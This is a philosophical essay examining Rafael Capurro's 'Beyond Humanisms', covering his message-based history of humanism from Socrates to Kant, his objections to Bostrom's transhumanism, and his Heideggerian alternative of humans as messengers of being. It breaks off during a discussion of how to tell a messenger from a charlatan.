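# Rafael Capurro's critique of transhumanism and posthumanism in "Beyond Humanisms"

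## The essay and its history of Western humanism

*Beyond Humanisms* (2011) is an essay by the Uruguayan philosopher Rafael Capurro about the habit of defining the human being. Capurro holds that the great Western humanisms, from Socrates to Kant, are wrong to settle what a human being is once and for all. He treats transhumanism, the movement to improve human capacities beyond their present limits through technology, as an exaggerated form of the same tradition. He is more sympathetic to posthumanism, the body of cultural theory that removes the human subject from the centre of thought and has no programme for improving people. Capurro himself proposes an ethics of hospitality and care.

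Capurro, born in Montevideo in 1945, spent most of his career in Germany. According to *Rafael Capurro*, a profile by the International Center for Information Ethics, he earned a philosophy degree in Buenos Aires, trained in documentation in Frankfurt and received his doctorate from Düsseldorf in 1978. He was a professor at Stuttgart Media University from 1986 to 2009. He founded the Center in 1999, and from 2000 to 2010 he served on the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. His field, information ethics, is the study of how people should live in a world shaped by information and communication technology. Before all this he was a Jesuit for eight years, as Capurro (2020) recalls in *The Age of Artificial Intelligences*, and that training influenced the essay.

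His doctoral study traced the etymology and history of the concept of information. The Latin *informatio* meant giving form to matter, moulding a mind or telling somebody something new. Modern usage kept only the sense of telling. While reading Thomas Aquinas on the knowledge of angels, Capurro also found a link between information and the Greek words for messenger and message, *angelos* and *angelía*. He developed this into a theory of messages and messengers, which he calls angeletics. It covers who sends a communication, who carries it, what the message is and who receives it.

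Capurro gave "Beyond Humanisms" as a keynote in Oxford in December 2010, at a conference on information ethics and the future of the humanities. It first appeared in print in 2011, in a volume on angeletics that he edited with John Holgate. A Japanese collection and the *Journal of New Frontiers in Spatial Concepts* reprinted it in 2012.

### The Heideggerian vocabulary

Capurro's background is in hermeneutics, the theory of how people interpret and understand, and in phenomenology, which describes things as they show themselves in experience. The essay draws on both mainly through Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), and its argument relies on a few of his terms.

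Being-in-the-world is Heidegger's term for human existence as always already involved with things and other people. A carpenter in her workshop, with a table to finish for a customer, reaches for her hammer without first perceiving a wooden stick with a metal head and concluding that it is a hammer. At no stage are mind and world separate. In a 1987 talk on artificial intelligence, Capurro used this idea to argue, following Hubert Dreyfus, that AI rests on explicit formal rules, whereas human understanding is embodied, shares a common world with others and belongs to a situation that it can also go beyond.

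In Capurro's reading of Heidegger, being is the open range of possible ways to understand things. A carpenter may understand a thing as a hammer, a detective as a murder weapon, and a dealer as an antique. Capurro follows the Heidegger scholar Thomas Sheehan in denying that being is a highest entity, a "Big Being" behind the things we know. When someone takes a thing in one way, other ways recede, so nobody ever has the whole range in view. Capurro uses "finitude" to mean this incompleteness together with mortality.

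Capurro argues against humanism that no single understanding of anything, including human beings, captures every way it can be understood. A doctrine that permanently defines the essence of the human therefore rules out other possible understandings. Capurro calls such a doctrine metaphysical, a word he defines by the "fixation of the 'humanum'", that is, of what makes humans human. The definition covers doctrines that contradict one another about what the essence is, because he objects to fixing any essence at all.

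### Who sends the message

Capurro tells the history of humanism as a history of messages. For each author, he asks what is the source of the message about what human beings are, and who may pass it on.

Capurro starts with two dialogues by Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates walks out of Athens to a shady place by the river Ilissus and declines to discuss whether the local myths are true. He says he has no time for this because he does not yet know himself, and that he learns from people in the city, not from trees. Capurro reads this as a refusal of messages from both gods and nature. The grounds for this refusal are in the *Ion*, where Socrates compares inspiration to a magnet that holds up a long chain of iron rings. The god moves the poet, who moves the reciter, who moves the crowd. The people in the chain have no knowledge of the subject, and they are not free because the god possesses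 them all.

Socrates replaces the chain with conversation, in which people test what they hear. For Capurro, the philosopher is still a messenger, but one whose ideas have to survive criticism. People are also still directed towards a god, whom Socrates conceives as a higher intellect, and reason is supposed to lift them beyond their mortal condition. Capurro calls this "bottom-up theocentrism".

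Christianity then joins the two models that Socrates had set against each other. The gospel (*euangelion*, "good news") comes from above, as the poets' messages did, while philosophical reason becomes the instrument for understanding and spreading it. Capurro thinks this combination is paradoxical and is made possible by the figure of Jesus, who is both divine and human, and who both brings the good news and is the good news. The Roman Catholic Church claimed to be the gospel's only legitimate interpreter. Martin Luther gave that right to each believer, which, in Capurro's terms, turned the receiver of the message into a critical sender. Although the movement towards the divine continues, Capurro concludes that once people may question a messenger in religion, they may also do so in politics.

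Capurro's account of the Renaissance relies on one thinker, Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, and his *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486). In Capurro's reading, Pico places humans in the middle of the chain of being, above the animals and a little below the angels. The true messages come from the angelic orders, which humans should emulate through philosophy and the liberal arts. Capurro notes that this middle position has returned in a technical version, with humans between the animals and an artificial superintelligence.

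With René Descartes, the sender becomes his own mind. He resolves to doubt every message and every messenger, including his own senses, and even supposes a powerful and malign deceiver. The only message that survives this doubt is that he exists, as long as he is thinking. Capurro, a former Jesuit, points out that Descartes went to a Jesuit school. He reads the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* as a secular counterpart to the rules by which Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the order, taught people to tell good spirits from bad.

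This certainty left a problem, which Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised in her correspondence with Descartes. She asked how an immaterial soul can move a body unless it "informs" the body and so is itself something material. Capurro takes her to be arguing from Aristotle, for whom the soul gives the body its form and the two make one being. Descartes answered that the union of soul and body is obscure to the intellect but very clear to the senses, and that people who never philosophise don't doubt it. He himself uses "inform" to mean that ideas communicate something to the mind. He thus keeps this old sense of *informatio* but drops the other, which joined the soul to matter.

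Descartes is left with a mind that trusts only itself and sees its own body and the whole world as things to master. Capurro calls this mind "worldless", a word he takes from Heidegger. However, in passages that Capurro quotes, Descartes grants that the mind depends strongly on the bodily organs and expects medicine, more than moral teaching, to make people wiser. Heidegger's word still fits to the extent that these passages present the body as an object for treatment and not a shared world in which one already lives.

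Immanuel Kant also places the sender of the message within us. As natural beings, humans obey causal laws like everything else, but as rational beings they can act on principles they give themselves, and so they have a dignity and not a price. The moral law is a message from what Kant calls our "true self", which is part of us but goes beyond the creatures that biology studies. It reaches us as a command because our natural side does not follow it of its own accord, as a perfect will would. Kant allows that there may be other rational beings, even divine ones, so Capurro describes Kant's humanism as centred on reason and not on the human species.

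### Two uses of "metaphysical"

The thinkers Capurro discusses disagree about who speaks to human beings. His case that they are all metaphysical is hard to follow because he uses the word in two ways. By his definition, a view is metaphysical if it fixes the human essence. In his readings, however, he usually calls thinkers metaphysical because they appeal to something beyond nature, which is the divine for Socrates, the angelic orders for Pico, and a rational realm outside the causal order for Kant. These are separate faults, if they are faults. A biologist who equates being human with having a particular genome fixes the essence without appealing to anything beyond nature, and someone could believe that human beings have a divine origin while leaving open what they are.

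In the lines Capurro quotes from the *Phaedrus*, Socrates wonders whether he is a monster more complicated than the serpent Typho or a gentler and simpler creature, and he does not answer the question. Kant denies that we can have any theoretical knowledge of our rational nature.

As Wearing (2024) explains in *Thinking Against Humanism*, humanism for Heidegger adopts the metaphysical tradition's interpretation of the human being without examining it. The human is the rational animal and, in modern times, the "subject". The writers Capurro discusses largely share that assumption. They disagree about where the message comes from, but nearly all of them hold that reason makes human beings fit to receive it. Heidegger's criticism does not require the assumption to be false. In the *Letter on "Humanism"*, written in 1946, he denies that he is rejecting such definitions as errors and complains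 that they fall short of the "proper dignity" of the human being. Capurro can therefore grant that humans reason, and object only when somebody treats this as a complete account of what they are. This is the best version of his claim, but it is weaker than the charge of fixation, because a writer might give up an unexamined assumption without giving up humanism.

### Does Pico fix a human essence?

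Pico della Mirandola is the hardest case for the essay. Capurro quotes the opening of Pico's speech, which describes man as the intermediary between creatures, the interpreter of nature and little lower than the angels, and presents this as Pico's own answer to the question of humanity's place. But Pico is listing other people's answers there, and he says that their reasons did not fully persuade him and miss the main point.

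Pico gives his own answer in a story about the creation. By the time God makes man, he has given out every place and every gift, so no model is left for the new creature. He therefore tells Adam that all other creatures live within laws laid down for them, whereas Adam may "trace for yourself the lineaments of your own nature". Pico also calls man a chameleon, while the angels are fixed in their mode of being for eternity. By Capurro's definition, then, the angels have a fixed essence and Adam is the only creature without one. Capurro mentions that Pico praises self-transformation, but he never asks how this can be reconciled with his charge.

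One reply open to Capurro is that Pico lets humans choose what to become but fixes what they ought to become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giovanni Pico della Mirandola* (2008, major revision 2024) gives this good support. It reads Pico's speech as a call for humans to stop being human and become angels, bodiless and finally selfless, and to dissolve in union with God. The entry traces the familiar picture of Pico as a prophet of freedom and dignity to historians who read him through Kant. Pico did not choose the speech's title, and a review in The New York Review of Books counts only two uses of "dignity" in the text, neither of them about man. This evidence is awkward for Capurro, who also writes of Pico's account of "human dignity", but it helps him on the larger matter, because someone else has chosen the goal of the freedom Pico describes.

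The other reply is that having no fixed nature is itself a nature, so Pico has still given human beings a fixed nature. Capurro should not accept this reply, because if calling human beings open gives them a fixed nature, then so does his own description of them as finite, open and involved in a world, and no position is left beyond humanism.

The first reply is the better one, but it changes the objection to Pico from defining the human to ranking the forms of life and prescribing the highest. This somewhat weakens the later argument. If every humanism fixed the human essence, and transhumanism were only exaggerated humanism, then transhumanism would share the fault and Capurro would not have to prove it again. But if Pico is an exception, at least one humanism begins from the freedom to remake oneself, which is close to what transhumanists say they want. Capurro then has to show from transhumanists'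 own writings that they fix an essence or a destination.

Capurro builds his short history of *Western* humanisms from only a handful of figures. He merely lists the names of humanism's critics from Marx and Nietzsche to Lacan, and Taoist and Japanese thought appear only in a footnote, as traditions with a similar distrust of humanism. Pico alone represents the Renaissance, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is nothing humanist in the 900 theses that his speech was meant to introduce. Capurro leaves out the scholars and orators who revived ancient Latin and Greek, on whom the philosopher Ernesto Grassi based his reply to Heidegger. Grassi (1992) argued that their thought starts from the poetic and rhetorical word and not from the question of what beings are. If he is right, a large part of historical humanism was never metaphysical in Heidegger's sense.

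The history ends with a passage from Kant's lectures on anthropology. Kant distinguishes what nature makes of human beings from what they can and should make of themselves, and he advises against speculating about the traces that memories leave in the brain. He writes that the effort is wasted because nobody knows the nerves and fibres involved or how to use them. Capurro comments that things have changed after two hundred years.

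## The objections to transhumanism

In Capurro's view, digital technology, nanotechnology, brain research and molecular biology have given people new means of changing themselves since Kant's time. Earlier humanists asked how human beings relate to God, or what the mind finds when it examines itself. The question now is what becomes of people who merge with digital devices or alter their biology. Such projects are usually called human enhancement, which means using science or technology to raise human capacities rather than to heal illness.

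Capurro takes his picture of transhumanism from three texts. The first is a passage in which the biologist Julian Huxley suggested the name for the belief that humanity as a whole can go beyond itself, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Capurro found it in the second text, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom dated the passage to 1927, but Capurro's note corrects the date to the late 1950s. Capurro also quotes a third text, *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), which Bostrom and the ethicist Julian Savulescu wrote as the introduction to a volume of essays they edited. They open by asking "Are we good enough?" and whether people who want to improve must keep to study and training or may also use science on their minds and bodies.

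*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005), which Capurro does not cite, describes the transhumanist programme more fully. Bostrom writes that transhumanists hope for longer healthy lives, greater intellectual and physical capacities, and more control over their moods. They want individuals to decide which technologies to use on themselves, and parents to decide for their future children. People who went far enough in this direction might become "posthuman", by which Bostrom means having capacities well above those of anyone alive today.

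### The charge of hyperhumanism

Capurro calls transhumanism "an exaggerated humanism or hyperhumanism", but he never says exactly what it exaggerates. The rest of the essay suggests that it is the humanist view of the human being as a creature that rises above its given condition through reason or divine help. On this reading, transhumanists keep that view but replace reason and divine help with technology, and drop the limits that earlier humanists accepted. If humanists were wrong to fix a definition of the human being, transhumanists repeat the mistake with more powerful tools.

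Transhumanists accept the half of this objection that traces their movement to humanism. Bostrom describes transhumanism as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* he claims Pico as a forerunner and quotes the lines in which God leaves Adam to shape himself. It is less clear that transhumanism fixes a human essence, since Pico's Adam is unfinished and Bostrom writes that human nature is "dynamic, partially human-made, and improvable", and that what we are depends on our technology and society as well as our DNA.

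Capurro quotes no transhumanist who defines the human being, but later critics have tried to supply that evidence. Lavina Faustmann (2021), in *Transhumanismo, el último suspiro de Dios*, also reads transhumanism as a new humanism and an heir of the Enlightenment. He argues that transhumanists need two closed definitions, one of what humans are (deficient, and technical by nature) and one of what they ought to become. Puzio (2023), in *The Future of Humanity*, likewise finds that transhumanists treat human nature as fixed and in need of repair, though they never work out what it consists of.

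Bostrom's word "improvable" gives these critics some support, because calling a change an improvement requires a scale of value, and he places health, intellect and self-control high on his. But he can rank these traits highly without fixing a human essence. As his history reports, he has also argued for exploring a "larger space of possible modes of being" because it might contain worthwhile ways of living that we cannot yet reach, which leaves open what humans might become. The charge that Bostrom fixes the human essence therefore fails. Critics can still make the weaker charge, which also applied to Pico, that he ranks some forms of life above others.

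Capurro and Lavina Faustmann agree about where transhumanism comes from but disagree about why that matters. Lavina Faustmann sees a political danger, because definitions of the fully human have been used to dominate people who fell short of them. Capurro worries that any such definition hides other ways of understanding ourselves. In Puzio's reading, transhumanists rank even a healthy young human below a machine and lack a basic affirmation of human beings. If she is right, transhumanism is a humanism only in Capurro's special sense of a doctrine about what humans are, not in the ordinary sense of valuing them.

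The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who shares many transhumanist ideas, rejects the word "hyper-humanism" in an article for the German magazine *zur debatte* (2023) that does not mention Capurro. He takes the word to mean that transhumanists care only about humans, and he replies that most of them want to extend the status of person to other living beings. This answers a critic like Biuso, who writes of an "anthropocentric hyperhumanism" in *Oltre l'umanismo, oltre l'umanitarismo* (2018), but not Capurro, who counts Kant as a humanist even though Kant's moral community is open to every rational being, human or not.

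Capurro backs up the charge with four objections. He gives them about a sentence each and leaves most of their premises unstated.

### The species and the individual

Capurro observes that transhumanists talk about the future of the human species. But a drug or an implant changes only the person who receives it. Unless an enhancement is genetic, children do not inherit it, and the species stays the same even if some of its members become stronger or cleverer. Capurro calls the creation of a whole transhuman species "extremely hypothetical and ethically problematic", and cites a 2009 opinion on synthetic biology from the European ethics group of which he was then a member.

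The objection applies to Huxley, who wrote of humanity transcending itself "in its entirety". An argument by the philosopher Norman Daniels, in the volume that Capurro quotes, also supports it. According to Bostrom and Savulescu, Daniels argues that human nature is a concept about populations, and that changing it would require acting on a whole population and on traits central to being human. By that standard, an inherited alteration in a few thousand families would not change human nature either, so Capurro concedes too much when he makes an exception for genetic change.

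The argument is weak where it moves from "not inherited" to "only some". Nobody inherits literacy, yet most people can now read. Bostrom and Savulescu use the same example, noting that learning to read alters the nervous system just as a drug does, and often for longer. How far an enhancement spreads depends on its price and on public policy. In the 2011 reprint of his history, Bostrom says transhumanists aim to make enhancements "safely available to all persons". He also thinks people modified in different ways and degrees would be more likely to overlap with unmodified people than to form a separate species.

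The remaining question is how enhancement would be distributed. According to Lavina Faustmann, the transhumanists who insist on social equality are a minority, and many of the best-known authors leave enhancement to individual choice. If so, making it available to all is more a hope than a plan. This is a good reason to provide enhancement publicly, but not a reason to reject it.

### A world left as it was

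The next objection draws on Heidegger's concept of being-in-the-world. If mind and world are never separate, a person cannot carry her abilities unchanged from one world to another. A lawyer's perfect memory for precedents is useful only where there are courts, colleagues and clients. In Capurro's view, transhumanists enhance the abilities of individuals but neglect everything that gives those abilities a point. "The world remains unenhanced", he writes, and traces this "worldless self-transcendence" back to Descartes.

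Yet just before this, Capurro quotes Bostrom and Savulescu asking who has access to an enhancement, who decides, in what social and political context, and with what side effects on others. They reach these questions by arguing that shoes, tea and notepads also enhance us, so calling something an "enhancement" does not make it morally special, and people must judge each practice by its circumstances. Their reasoning therefore does take society into account.

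Capurro could borrow a rejoinder from Lavina Faustmann, who complains that transhumanists ask what to improve and how to distribute the improvements, but not why we should improve at all. In such questions, society is the setting where an enhancement turns out well or badly, not part of the person it changes. But Bostrom and Savulescu go further than their questions. They consider the view that all tools and institutions are external enhancements, and remark, as Capurro could have, that without them we would soon die and "maybe we would not even be fully human" in the meantime. Their objection is that so broad a concept is useless for defining a field of ethics, not that it is false.

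The link to Descartes is also open to dispute, because many transhumanists reject his division between mind and body. According to Sorgner, most of them are naturalists, who regard human beings as wholly part of nature. He himself holds that reason belongs to the evolved body rather than being an "immaterial spark", and that each person acquires it by learning a language from parents and culture. He adds that a smartphone can count as an extension of its owner's mind.

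This rules out dualism but not worldlessness. Someone who believes that a person is a brain rejects the immaterial soul but still places the whole person inside the skull. Puzio finds this belief in several transhumanist authors, who trace character, moral choice and happiness to genes or neurons. Some of them expect brain stimulation or drugs to make people happy regardless of how, or with whom, they live. Following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she replies that perception, feeling and conscious experience arise from the brain, the body and the surroundings together.

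Mind uploading is the extreme case. Bostrom's history describes a procedure in which technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run the result on a computer. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive this, and Sorgner finds uploading highly implausible. Capurro's objection is strong against uploading and happiness by prescription, but weak against Sorgner, who holds that upbringing and culture help to make the person.

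### Fragility and givenness

Capurro also accuses transhumanists of "naive optimism" about overcoming "the fragility and givenness of human existence". By givenness he means that people do not choose their body, birthplace or lifespan. At that point he only refers to an essay by Andreas Woyke, but he later provides an argument by quoting Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword, who define human dignity as an attitude that people should cultivate in the face of finitude and vulnerability. If they are right, anyone who hopes to abolish vulnerability has misunderstood what dignity requires, and if vulnerability cannot be abolished, the hope is also naive.

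Bostrom had already answered a similar argument from Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council and wanted people to respect "the special gift that is our own given nature". Bostrom replies that we have no reason to keep something merely because nature gave it to us. Nature also gives us cancer, malaria, dementia and ageing, and our own nature includes a readiness to murder, rape and torture.

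The political philosopher Michael Sandel has a subtler version, in which he argues that the drive to master our own nature destroys our appreciation of talents as gifts. Bostrom and Savulescu answer that this is a guess about psychology, since an enhanced person could still know how much she owes to nature or luck. Their volume, *Human Enhancement*, also contains a longer reply by Frances Kamm, which the book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought refuted all of Sandel's arguments.

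Unlike Kass, Capurro rejects the idea of a fixed human nature, so he cannot ask anyone to preserve it. He argues that everyone begins from a situation they did not make. Bostrom's list shows that people may refuse particular gifts, but it does not show that anyone could begin from nothing, and one of Bostrom's own cases suggests the opposite. Bostrom says that a child whose parents selected her genes has as much choice over her life as if chance had selected them. That is plausible, but it also means that her genes are just as given to her as anyone's.

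Whether the optimism is naive depends on the author. Bostrom writes that "not all change is progress" and that some ways of modifying human nature would be debasing. Max More, who wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism, is more optimistic. Puzio quotes him as expecting nanotechnology to bring "practically complete control over the structure of matter", human bodies included. Puzio answers with the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's argument that technology turns old vulnerabilities into new ones. An uploaded mind, for example, would be safe from infection but not from failing hardware. Capurro is right about More, but his argument against Bostrom does not follow. Some givenness will always remain, as Capurro says, but that does not mean we should put up with any particular illness or weakness.

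### Breakdown and "de-enhancement"

Capurro's last objection is that transhumanists leave out the possibility that enhancing technologies will break down, or that enhancement will turn into "de-enhancement", as in the works of Aldous Huxley, C. S. Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien. This claim can be checked against what transhumanists have written.

Transhumanists had written about breakdown well before Capurro's lecture of December 2010. In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for events that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. In the reprint of his history, he recounts that he ranked dangers from nanotechnology and superintelligent machines high among these risks.

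The volume that Capurro quotes ends with a chapter by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg on why interventions in complex, poorly understood bodies often fail or backfire. According to Bostrom and Savulescu's summary of the chapter, anyone who recommends an enhancement should explain why, if it is such a good thing, human beings have not already evolved to have it. A satisfactory answer might be that conditions have changed since our ancestors' time, that evolution favoured something other than what we value, or that evolution could not have produced the enhancement. Bostrom and Sandberg advise extreme caution if there is no such answer.

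Bostrom addresses de-enhancement in his discussion of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He points out that the people in the novel are not enhanced, and that their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them in mind and character. He thinks the best protection is to defend individual choice against any such rulers. That remedy does not help when people's free choices together leave them worse off, a problem the same volume also covers. In Bostrom and Savulescu's summary of a chapter by Peter Singer, height is an advantage only to those who are taller than others. If everyone grew six inches, nobody would gain and everyone would need more food and larger vehicles, even though no device had failed and no tyrant had forced the change.

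If the objection is that transhumanists don't discuss the subject, it is false, since they discuss it in a book that Capurro had in front of him. He could still argue that the proposed safeguards are too weak. One reason, which Puzio gives, is that transhumanists overlook how far social pressure and competition limit the individual freedom they rely on.

### A life of 150 years

Suppose a yearly injection, started at forty, slows ageing so much that people stay healthy until nearly 150 and then die. The effect is not hereditary.

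If the injection is expensive, the point about species and individuals fully applies, because a few people would live to 150 while the rest died at 80. Bostrom and Savulescu report Christine Overall's view that sex, race and class largely determine who gets such benefits. She adds that the same treatment could promote equality, since extra decades may be the only chance of a full life for old people who have lived in deprivation. Public provision would remove most of the objection about unequal access.

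The world around an enhanced person remains unenhanced, which is a harder problem. A woman of 120 whose husband and friends never had the injection has outlived almost everyone who shared her memories. Her pension was designed for someone who would die forty years earlier, and her profession may no longer exist. Capurro is right to insist that the injection's value to her depends on things no injection can change. But the example is also a reason to change the world along with the body, because societies can reform pensions and careers, and her friends would still be alive if they had also had the injection.

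Fragility is an objection to the injection only if someone promises too much for it. Wanting to avoid dementia at eighty is not naive. But the treated woman now depends on a yearly supply and has seventy more years in which to suffer accidents and bereavements. There is also a real risk of breakdown, since her body might outlast her memory. Bostrom and Sandberg's test is useful here. One possible answer is that evolution favours having descendants over living long. This would explain why we did not evolve the benefits of a treatment we value, but it would not show that the treatment is safe.

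None of this would end finitude in Heidegger's sense. In *Being and Time* he treats death as a possibility that accompanies the whole of life, certain to come but at no known date, and not simply as an event at the end. A woman of forty who expects another 110 years will plan differently, but she may still die on her way home from the clinic. The Marquis de Condorcet, a forerunner of transhumanism quoted in Bostrom's history, speculated in the eighteenth century that the human lifespan might increase without any fixed limit, but he still denied that man would become immortal.

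In Capurro's reading, finitude also means that no understanding of things is ever complete, and this would be true even of someone who could not die. With 150 years, the woman could be a surgeon first and a pianist afterwards, but she could not spend her thirties fully committed to both. Whichever she chose would shape how she later saw the other. More time would let her interpret things in more ways, but only one after another.

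This conclusion both supports and limits Capurro's criticism. If no length of life can abolish finitude, a longer life does not threaten it, and finitude alone is no reason to refuse the injection. Capurro can object to people who offer the injection as an escape from the human condition, but not to a patient who simply wants another seventy years.

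## Posthumanism and Capurro's alternative

Capurro directs his criticism at transhumanism, which he calls "antithetical" to posthumanism. He largely shares the aim he finds among posthumanists of decentring the human subject, which means giving up the idea that everything else gets its meaning from a self-governing human mind. He traces the posthumanist debate to cultural criticism and systems theory, and names Michel Foucault, Donna Haraway, Katherine Hayles and Niklas Luhmann among its sources.

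The two movements are easy to confuse because both talk about the "posthuman". In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter distinguishes a being that will come after humans from thought that comes after humanism. Transhumanists look forward to such a being, and in his view they "tend to think they know where we need to go". The critical posthumanists he works with question the humanist idea of the human but do not want to get rid of human beings. This supports Capurro's contrast between the movements on aims, although their subject matter overlaps. Capurro himself first cites Haraway and Hayles as landmarks in the debate about technological self-manipulation, and later as sources of posthumanism.

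Capurro takes a definition of posthumanism from the literary theorist Cary Wolfe, who writes that his posthumanism "opposes the fantasies of disembodiment and autonomy" inherited from humanism and is not about a time after the body. If the dream of leaving the body comes from humanism, then transhumanists who hope to upload their minds are late humanists, which fits Capurro's charge of hyperhumanism.

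The philosopher Rosi Braidotti wants to overcome the habit of putting humans at the centre by relating human life (*bios*) to life in general (*zoe*). Capurro agrees, with the reservation that human selves have "unique cultural and historical expressions", which deserve no less care and respect than we owe to all living beings. His sentence is probably missing a "not". As printed, it credits people who link human life to all life with "a commanding view" of the human self, just after Capurro has noted Braidotti's admission that nobody can survey history in that way. Herbrechter has a similar reservation about Braidotti's school. He calls human beings "singularities" but says this does not make them exceptional, and he warns them not to argue themselves "out of the picture" when they have a special responsibility for the planet.

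Capurro takes a replacement for the older humanists' "beyond" from Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science. He quotes Latour as writing that we have never left transcendence, because things stay present only by way of an *envoi*, which Capurro translates as "message". A law, for instance, stays in force because clerks copy it, judges cite it and police officers act on it. Each of them carries the law beyond where it was without leaving the world. "Sending" would be a closer translation of *envoi*, and "message" makes Latour sound more like a theorist of messages than he is.

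### No final account of the human

Capurro goes back to Heidegger for his own alternative. After Jean-Paul Sartre argued in a 1945 lecture that existentialism was a humanism, the French philosopher Jean Beaufret asked Heidegger how to restore meaning to the word "humanism". Heidegger answers in the *Letter on "Humanism"*, "I wonder whether that is necessary", and remarks that "-isms" have long been suspect. Capurro thinks the danger is that an "-ism" turns what makes us human into a perennial essence. He adds that going beyond humanism does not mean turning against human beings.

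This complaint does not fit Sartre easily. Chernilo (2017) reports in *The Humanism Debate Revisited* that Sartre rejected any "given and immutable human nature" and held that man is only what he makes of himself. Capurro follows Heidegger in still calling this essentialism, because Sartre merely reverses the old order of essence and existence. Capurro does not explain why human nature would still be fixed after the reversal.

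Capurro's positive argument is only a few dense sentences long. He starts from the idea that people always understand a thing *as* something, and so lose sight of its other possibilities. The carpenter and the detective, for example, understand the same hammer differently. Since human beings are finite, they cannot even know whether a list of these possibilities is complete. He concludes that no account of anything is final, including any account of the human being.

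To see this, Capurro says, we have to shift our attention from what a thing is to what we take it as. He compares this shift to viewing Hans Holbein's painting *The Ambassadors*, in which viewers standing in the usual place see a smear across the floor and can recognise it as a skull only when they look from the side.

The argument is sound if "final" means "complete", but it does not follow that nothing permanently true can be said about human beings. "Humans are mortal", for example, is far from a complete description, but it will remain true. Capurro needs truths of this kind for his own description of human beings, so the difficulty that arose over Pico returns, and openness may simply be Capurro's version of the fixed essence. The same objection can be raised against Heidegger, who asks what the humanity of man consists in and answers, "It lies in his essence" (quoted by Chernilo).

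Capurro's best defence is to apply the argument to himself. His account of human beings as interpreters also leaves something out. Chernilo cites a complaint by Heidegger's former student Hans Jonas that Heidegger never found room in philosophy for the statement "I am hungry". Capurro does not contradict himself if he admits that his own account is partial and open to revision. But then he cannot fault humanism in particular for being partial, since every account is. The fault lies in presenting a partial account as complete. Capurro would have to show in each case that a humanist or transhumanist does this, and he has not shown it for Bostrom.

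This defence also shows where Capurro really disagrees with Sartre. Both deny that humans have a ready-made nature, but Sartre thinks humans are their own lawgivers, while Capurro thinks they always start from a world and a language they did not make. They disagree about how far people determine what they are, which is a better question than whether either of them believes in an essence.

### Messengers without a centre

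If human beings do not invent the ways in which they understand things, they must receive them from somewhere and hand them on. Capurro therefore calls humans messengers of being. They pass on a "world", meaning a whole framework within which people can understand things as one thing or another. His example is a paradigm change in science, as Thomas Kuhn described it, when researchers reinterpret the facts that had seemed to prove a theory. After Copernicus, for instance, an astronomer could understand the same sunset as an effect of the earth's turning.

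Such a messenger does more than relay a message. Capurro quotes Heidegger as saying that the messenger must already come from the message but must also have gone towards it. He takes from Luhmann the idea that a message is only an offer of meaning, with no definite content until the receiver makes choices. The receiver can also become a sender. No one controls the exchange, so Capurro can say that humans share the openness of the world "without ever occupying a center".

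Capurro relies on Heidegger, who may never have moved humans from the centre. In *The Ends of Man*, a 1968 lecture, Derrida (1972) argues that man keeps a subtle privilege in Heidegger's thought. To ask what being means in *Being and Time*, Heidegger has to choose an entity to question. He chooses us, the entity that asks, because we already have a vague understanding of being and are close to ourselves. Heidegger calls this entity *Dasein* to avoid the traditional idea of man, but in Derrida's words *Dasein*, "though not man, is nevertheless nothing other than man".

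Derrida finds the same attraction in the *Letter*. Heidegger fears technology because it threatens the essence of man, and he says care tends towards "bringing man back to his essence". His images for the relation between man and being, such as the house, the neighbour, the guard and the voice, all suggest closeness. Derrida concludes that Heidegger gives man a new dignity and does not displace him, though he does not accuse Heidegger of making man the master of being.

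Capurro counts Derrida among the sources of posthumanism but does not discuss this lecture. He concedes that *Dasein* looks centred on humans "at first sight", but replies that it no longer does once the reader switches from "is" to "as". That does not answer Derrida, who can ask who makes the switch. Capurro's statement that every being is a messenger, not only human beings, is a stronger reply. Yet in setting out his alternative he describes only human messengers, such as Socrates and the psychoanalyst. Derrida found the same problem in Kant, who insists that the moral law holds for all rational beings but can cite only man as an example.

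Capurro's essay ends by saying that the call to make sense of being is, "as far as we know", our call. Heidegger makes nearly the same reservation in a passage of the *Letter* that Derrida quotes, saying that only man exists in this way "as far as our experience shows". Capurro thus keeps a privilege for human beings, but discovering another interpreter of being would end it.

Capurro can defend his view by distinguishing having a special task from being the purpose or measure of everything else. Chernilo draws a similar line between humanism, which affirms human dignity, and anthropocentrism, which makes humans the measure of all things. For example, a night nurse has a task that her sleeping patients lack, but the ward does not exist for her sake. This is the best answer to Derrida, but it concedes part of his point. Capurro no longer treats humans as masters, but he still treats them as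 intermediaries, as Pico did on his reading. He even borrows the phrase *creaturarum internuntium*, "intermediary between creatures", for his own view.

Chernilo has the opposite worry, that Heidegger leaves humans so dependent on being that they can only receive meaning and never create it. He thinks someone who only receives meaning cannot be responsible for much. This is less of a problem for Capurro, whose messengers can question the framework they were given and go beyond it.

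### The messenger and the charlatan

Anyone who questions a whole framework may meet fierce resistance, as Socrates did. Frauds meet it too, so Capurro asks how to tell a messenger of being from a charlatan, which he calls "discernment of spirits", a phrase borrowed from Ignatius of Loyola. His test, which he calls Socratic, is whether the messenger "holds on to the openness of Being". A charlatan instead announces an absolute truth, which in time becomes a political, religious or pseudo-scientific ideology. The charlatan behaves like an "almighty sender" and no longer passes on anything that others may question. Capurro adds that there are many degrees between the two, and that manipulation and self-deception can always distort the judgement.

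If openness is a matter of tone, there is an obvious problem, because a false claim can be made modestly. Suppose a man selling a worthless memory pill says that his is just one way of looking at the brain, that science keeps changing, and that customers should make up their own minds. A chemist who has analysed the pill says flatly that it contains nothing but sugar. Judged by tone, the seller would count as open and the chemist would not.

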